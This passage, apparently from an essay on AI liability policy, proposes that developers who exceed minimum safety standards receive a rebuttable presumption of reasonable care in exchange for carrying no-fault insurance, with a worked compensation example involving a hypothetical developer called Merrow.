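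Legal protection is harder to add without taking something from victims, but insurance could reduce their loss. A legislature could grant developers that exceeded the minimum a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, limited to the risks an auditor had tested. In return, they would have to carry insurance that paid victims without proof of fault, as the nuclear industry's does after the worst accidents. Suppose Merrow qualified, with $500 million of cover, and someone used its model to kill 150 people. The insurance would pay each family about $3.3 million. If courts valued each death at $10 million, each family could still sue for the other $6.7 million, but in a negligence case they would have to overcome the presumption.
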